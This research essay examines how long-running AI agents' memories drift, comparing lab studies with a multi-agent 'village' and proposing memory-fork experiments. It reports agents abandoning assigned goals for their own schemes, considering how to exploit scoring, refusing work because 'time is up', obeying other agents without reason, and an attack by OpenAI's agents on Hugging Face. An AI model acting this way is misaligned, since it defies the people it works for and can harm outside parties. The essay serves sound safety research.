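Not every memory system gets worse with use. *Remember Before You're Asked* (2026) tested its own system over 20 consecutive rounds of consolidation on nine long dialogues. The share of newly written entries that contained invented material barely changed, from 27% after one round to 25% after 20, but the system kept about 12 to 13% fewer rare facts by the end. The design of the memory therefore matters as well as the number of rewrites.

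But each of those 20 rounds used the same finished conversation. No agent acted on an invented entry and then collected new "evidence" for it, which seems to be how Gemini came to blame its missed clicks on an enemy. An error rate of one in four is also high, even if it is stable.

*Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) is more pessimistic. One of its experiments, set in a simulated online shop, has a useful design for studying the village. The researchers built memories from 128 perfect demonstrations and, separately, from 128 unfiltered attempts by a small model, most of which scored less than perfectly. The unfiltered attempts are closer to what agents in the village produce. Comparing memories from the two sources can help show whether a bad memory comes from bad experience or from the way a model condenses it.

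The evidence on abandoned goals is more mixed. *Facts as First Class Objects* scattered 20 requirements through an 88-turn conversation. Each was unusual, such as using version 3.11 of a programming language rather than 3.12, so that a model wouldn't meet it just by making its usual choice. After three rounds of summarizing, the model got 46% of them right and had lost 53%. For the lost ones, it went back to the usual choice without any sign of uncertainty.

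Summarizing can't erase a village agent's goal in this way, because Binksmith and his colleagues repeat the goal in its prompt, but it can erase advice that staff give in the chat. In 2025 Gemini 2.5 Pro's memory lost the rule to assume operator error, and Gemini went back to seeing bugs everywhere. This is probably the closest match between a village episode and a laboratory result, since in both cases an instruction disappeared over several rewrites and the model returned to its default behavior. A researcher with the archive could count how many rewrites the rule survived, to see whether the change also took a similar amount of experience in both cases.

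DeepSeek-V3.2 promotes its own schemes while its assigned goal is in its context, so forgetting doesn't explain the behavior. The coding agents in the 2026 tests also broke instructions that were in their context, but they were under growing outside pressure. Nobody has shown that DeepSeek was under similar pressure.

Drift that spreads from one agent to another should be the easiest kind to study in a short run, because it can happen within minutes. Claude Opus 4.5 began to doubt its own blog reply three minutes after another agent questioned the reply. Researchers could give one agent in a group a harmless, oddly specific false belief, then run copies of the group with and without a shared chat. Emergence World changed which agents were grouped together but didn't track a single belief.

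For self-made rules, Ng and colleagues haven't linked their agents' edits to later actions, and many of the agents died early. Hale, for example, died before its first reflection in six of its nine runs. A laboratory version of Luna's case would need an agent that survives, a goal that requires contact with others, and a count of both rules and contacts over time.

The missing evidence on cooperation is from the village. Kumar and colleagues showed that removing memory removed favors and coalitions, which is good evidence of a mechanism in their setting. In the village, new models and separate goals could explain most of the change in cooperation, and a short run can't reproduce the cause until someone has established what it was.

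### Counting experience in consolidations

Days are a poor unit for comparing how much experience agents have had. The survey *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) gives the example of an agent that goes through 350 turns and at least three rounds of summarizing in a week. According to AI Digest, Gemini 2.5 Pro takes 176 actions an hour, so it takes 350 in two hours. The village's working day has also grown from two hours to eight. An agent that ran around the clock would reach Gemini's 2,038 hours in 12 weeks.

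Actions are a better unit, but counting them misses the step where most of the damage seems to happen, which is when an agent condenses its recent actions into a note. Until then, it can check a fresh mistake against those actions. This fits the reflection experiment by Ng and colleagues, in which runs of equal length produced more changes when the scaffold gave agents more chances to revise themselves. For studying drift, the number of memory consolidations is therefore a more sensible measure of experience than the number of actions.

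At one consolidation per 40 actions, a 600-action run would include about 15 consolidations, while Gemini's 358,414 computer actions would include roughly 9,000. The table applies the same conversion to other runs.

| Run | Length | Actions per agent | Equivalent consolidations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ng and colleagues, reflection experiment | 40 steps | up to 40 | 1 |
| Ng and colleagues, water experiment | up to 300 steps | up to 300 | 7 |
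| Example in *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* | 1 week | 350 | 9 |
| A 600-action run | 3.4 hours at Gemini's pace | 600 | 15 |
| Claude agents in Emergence World's mixed town | 15 days | about 4,100 | 100 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro in the village | 19 months | 358,414 | 9,000 |

The last column is only a common scale, since the laboratory agents used other memory systems, but it changes how the studies compare. The Claude agents in Emergence World's mixed town took about as many actions in 15 days as Gemini takes in 23 hours, or about three of the village's eight-hour days.

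The figure of 9,000 consolidations is an estimate and may be off. Binksmith counts chat messages among the 40 actions, and adding Gemini's 43,181 messages raises the estimate to about 10,000. If each of Gemini's 10,281 computer sessions, which average about 35 actions, ended in one consolidation, the total would be similar. But the memory table in AI Digest's dataset averages one row for every seven computer turns. If every row were a consolidation, Gemini would have had about 52,000, almost six times the original estimate. Researchers should check the figure against Gemini's own rows.

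Researchers should also count additions and rewrites separately, because only a rewrite replaces the old text. AI Digest says rewrites are uncommon but doesn't give a number. Suppose, for illustration, that an agent has to rewrite its memory when it reaches 15,000 characters, cuts it to 7,500, and adds 500 at each consolidation. It would then rewrite once every 15 consolidations. A 600-action run would include one rewrite, while Gemini's history would include about 600, so the short run would hardly test what months of rewriting do to a belief.

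A laboratory could speed this up by lowering the length limit, which would force more frequent rewrites. But the agent would then have less room for detail, which might itself cause errors. Running the normal and faster versions side by side for a while would show whether they produce the same changes.

Extrapolating from a short run is risky because nobody knows whether each consolidation has the same effect. *Agent Drift* (2026) projects that decline speeds up, with its rate more than doubling between the first 100 interactions and interactions 300 to 400, but those numbers are simulated. *Remember Before You're Asked* found no build-up of invented material. A short test will make an agent look safer than it is if errors compound, as they seem to have done in Gemini's memory, but it will exaggerate the eventual change if the agent settles into a habit early and keeps it.

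### What a shorter run leaves out

Even a laboratory that reached 9,000 consolidations in a few weeks would miss some of what happens in the village.

No new models joined during Emergence World, so it can't show whether newcomers pick up old habits, as Kimi K2.6 possibly did, or whether established agents change how they work around a more capable colleague. Akkil and colleagues report that the survivors in the mixed town approved a new member called Lux and published a welcome letter, but Lux never appeared.

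Short runs also rarely move from one goal to an unrelated one. The village had gone through about 45 goals by July 2026. Changing goals helps researchers recognize value drift, because a new value should carry over from one goal to the next. The agents in SCARCE carried their memories through up to four tasks, but the tasks were all of the same kind.

The internet changes as well. Emergence World kept some of this change by giving its agents live news, weather and web access. Its developers note that researchers can turn these signals off to make runs repeatable. Researchers therefore have to choose between repeatable runs and runs where the live internet can present agents with something unexpected.

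Rare events are harder to include in short runs. The hack of Claude Opus 4.6's trading account may have changed how the agent treated everyone who asked it for money. If such an event happens to an agent once in 2,000 hours, a 3.5-hour run has about a 1 in 600 chance of including it. A thousand runs would probably include one or two, but each run would end before anyone saw the long-term effects. Researchers can instead stage shocks like this, which Emergence World's platform supports, but only ones they have thought of.

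These omissions matter more to someone predicting what a deployed agent will do than to someone studying how memory works, who wants as few other influences as possible.

### Starting new runs from old memories

A fork lets researchers start from a copy of an agent's memory without repeating the months that produced it. They could copy Gemini 2.5 Pro's memory after months 1, 6 and 12 (late May 2025, late October 2025 and late April 2026). They would then give each copy to the same model, with the same prompt, tools and tasks.

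The tasks could use small web pages that the researchers built themselves. Most would work, and a few would have a broken button. The researchers would then count how often Gemini reports a fault in a working page. Because they would already know which pages were broken, the result wouldn't depend on narration.

Two more groups would serve as controls. One would start with a blank memory, because the habit may come from the model rather than from its memory; Kozobarich and Horwitz saw similar trouble in Gemini 3 Pro. The other would start with a different agent's memory from the same date, because any long text about village life might affect how a model behaves.

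| False fault reports | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Rise from month 1 to month 12, and are rare in both control groups | Drift through Gemini's own memory |
| Equally common in every group, including the blank one | A tendency of the model |
| Equally common with all three of Gemini's memories, and rare in both control groups | An early change that then stayed the same |
| Common with the other agent's memory too, but rare with a blank one | Shared village beliefs, or the effect of any long memory |

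*Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents* (2026) is the closest laboratory version of this experiment. It used a simulated world with an authoritarian agent. The researchers saved agents' memories at several points and then swapped them. They gave the authoritarian agent's memory to 20 other agents, and those agents' memories to the authoritarian agent, while each agent kept its own character. Each combination then did a set of 40 tasks, which the researchers scored on 105 measures of behavior.

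Transplanting the memory changed an agent's behavior slightly more than transplanting the character did. The gap was 0.037 on the paper's scale, or about 9% of the overall shift, so the two mattered about equally. A memory from one history can therefore change how another agent behaves. Chance would produce a gap this large about 2% of the time. But all 20 pairs shared the same authoritarian agent, world and model, so we can't tell from them how general the effect is.

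The researchers also copied the final state of the world and restarted it three times, once unchanged and twice with memories swapped. A village fork should include an unchanged restart too, since restarting alone may change how agents behave.

A fork that counts yes-or-no outcomes needs many runs. Suppose Gemini falsely reports a fault in 10% of runs with its first memory and 20% with its last. Researchers usually accept a 5% risk of seeing a difference that isn't there and want an 80% chance of detecting one that is. The number of runs they need is then approximately

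runs per group = 7.84 × (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.8) / (0.2 − 0.1)² = 196

or about 200. The 7.84 comes from the chosen risk and chance of detection. A rise from 10% to 40% would take only about 30 runs per group. The runs also have to be independent, so 200 pages in a single session wouldn't do, because an agent that blames the first page may blame the next for the same reason.

Five groups of 200 runs make 1,000 in total. In June 2026 the village cost on the order of $10,000 a month for a little over 15 agents working 20 hours a week, or roughly $8 per agent-hour. At Gemini's pace, 1,000 runs of 40 actions would cost around $2,000, and 1,000 runs of 600 actions around $27,000. These figures are rough because models differ in price, but the 40-action runs would fit within the research grants AI Digest has announced.

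The shorter version measures the effect of a memory at one moment. Longer runs in which the agent keeps consolidating could show whether the memory continues to change in the same direction. Either way, 200 runs from one memory only establish the effect of that memory. Three memories from Gemini all come from one agent's history, so a claim about agents in general would require forks of several agents.

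Retired models are the most serious obstacle. Sometimes an agent leaves the village because a company has shut down its model, and then nobody can fork it properly. Akkil and colleagues plan to name the closest available successor when this happens to the models in their study. That helps, but *Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?* (2026) warns that a new model may interpret another model's notes differently. It studies this by having one model write a memory and another answer questions from it, with randomized answer codes so that the second model can't rely on its training. A successor could still show whether Gemini's later notes have a stronger effect than its earlier ones, but not what Gemini would have done with them.

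The experiment is still possible for Gemini 2.5 Pro. In autumn 2026 a human collaborator told it that its model might be retired, and it wrote a farewell, but the news was wrong. Google could still retire the model at any time, so this fork is more urgent than most.

The unpublished prompts are less of a problem. If every group gets the same reconstructed prompt, the comparison between groups is still fair, although the rates may differ from those in the village. AI Digest could also run the experiment itself with the original prompts.

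Agents keep part of their experience in files and online repositories, so a fork with only the memory text would remember less than the original. The memory also refers to real accounts and colleagues. The researchers would have to replace these with copies so that the fork doesn't email real people or notice that they are missing.

### The comparison with the Hugging Face incident

Village staff made a looser comparison at the end of August 2026, after OpenAI reported on its agents' attack on Hugging Face. They argued that observers of the village could have predicted many of OpenAI's findings.

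The setups were very different. The village had 27 agents, each on a different model, with internet access, a shared chat and an address for reaching staff. OpenAI ran about 1,200 copies of two models. Most of the copies were supposed to work alone, without internet access or any way to communicate, and some ran without cybersecurity safeguards.

Staff found village examples of most of the patterns from the short runs. In both settings, some agents took charge, and groups left the assigned goal for projects of their own. Agents divided up the work, left notes for each other and got in each other's way. They accepted instructions from other agents without a clear reason and thought about how to exploit the scoring. Some refused to take part in what others were doing.

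Other patterns didn't match or couldn't be compared. Village agents didn't turn to desperate strategies when staff asked them to reduce global poverty, a task staff consider impossible. Staff haven't seen agents give up their goals to benefit the group. They haven't studied time pressure, beyond noticing that some agents keep checking the clock or refuse work because "time is up". They can't compare hidden cooperation, because village agents cooperate in the open.

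The short and long runs match in behavior, but some of the matches are loose. For conflicting goals, the staff's example is Claude Sonnet 4.6 refusing to play a saboteur, which is very different from breaking into a website. Several examples also come from other companies' models. In the village, DeepSeek-V3.2 takes charge most often and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol least often, so someone who had watched only the village might not have expected OpenAI's agents to organize themselves around a leader.

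Staff warn that they chose their examples in hindsight. With more than a year of logs from dozens of agents, they could probably have found an example of almost anything. They also searched the village only for behaviors OpenAI had reported, so the comparison leaves out common village habits that OpenAI's agents lacked. A fairer test would be for staff to write down which behaviors they expect, and roughly how often, before the next such report appears.

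Most of the shared patterns aren't drift either, since agents can take charge or divide up work on their first day. GPT-5.6 Luna's caution about contacting people may be drift, but OpenAI's agents also avoided contacting people, because they worried about social engineering (manipulating someone into breaking the rules). If OpenAI's models are reluctant to contact people even without months of village memories, Luna's caution probably comes more from its training than from its experience. The evidence is weak, because OpenAI hadn't given its agents any way to reach the researchers, and Luna cited consent rather than fear of manipulation.
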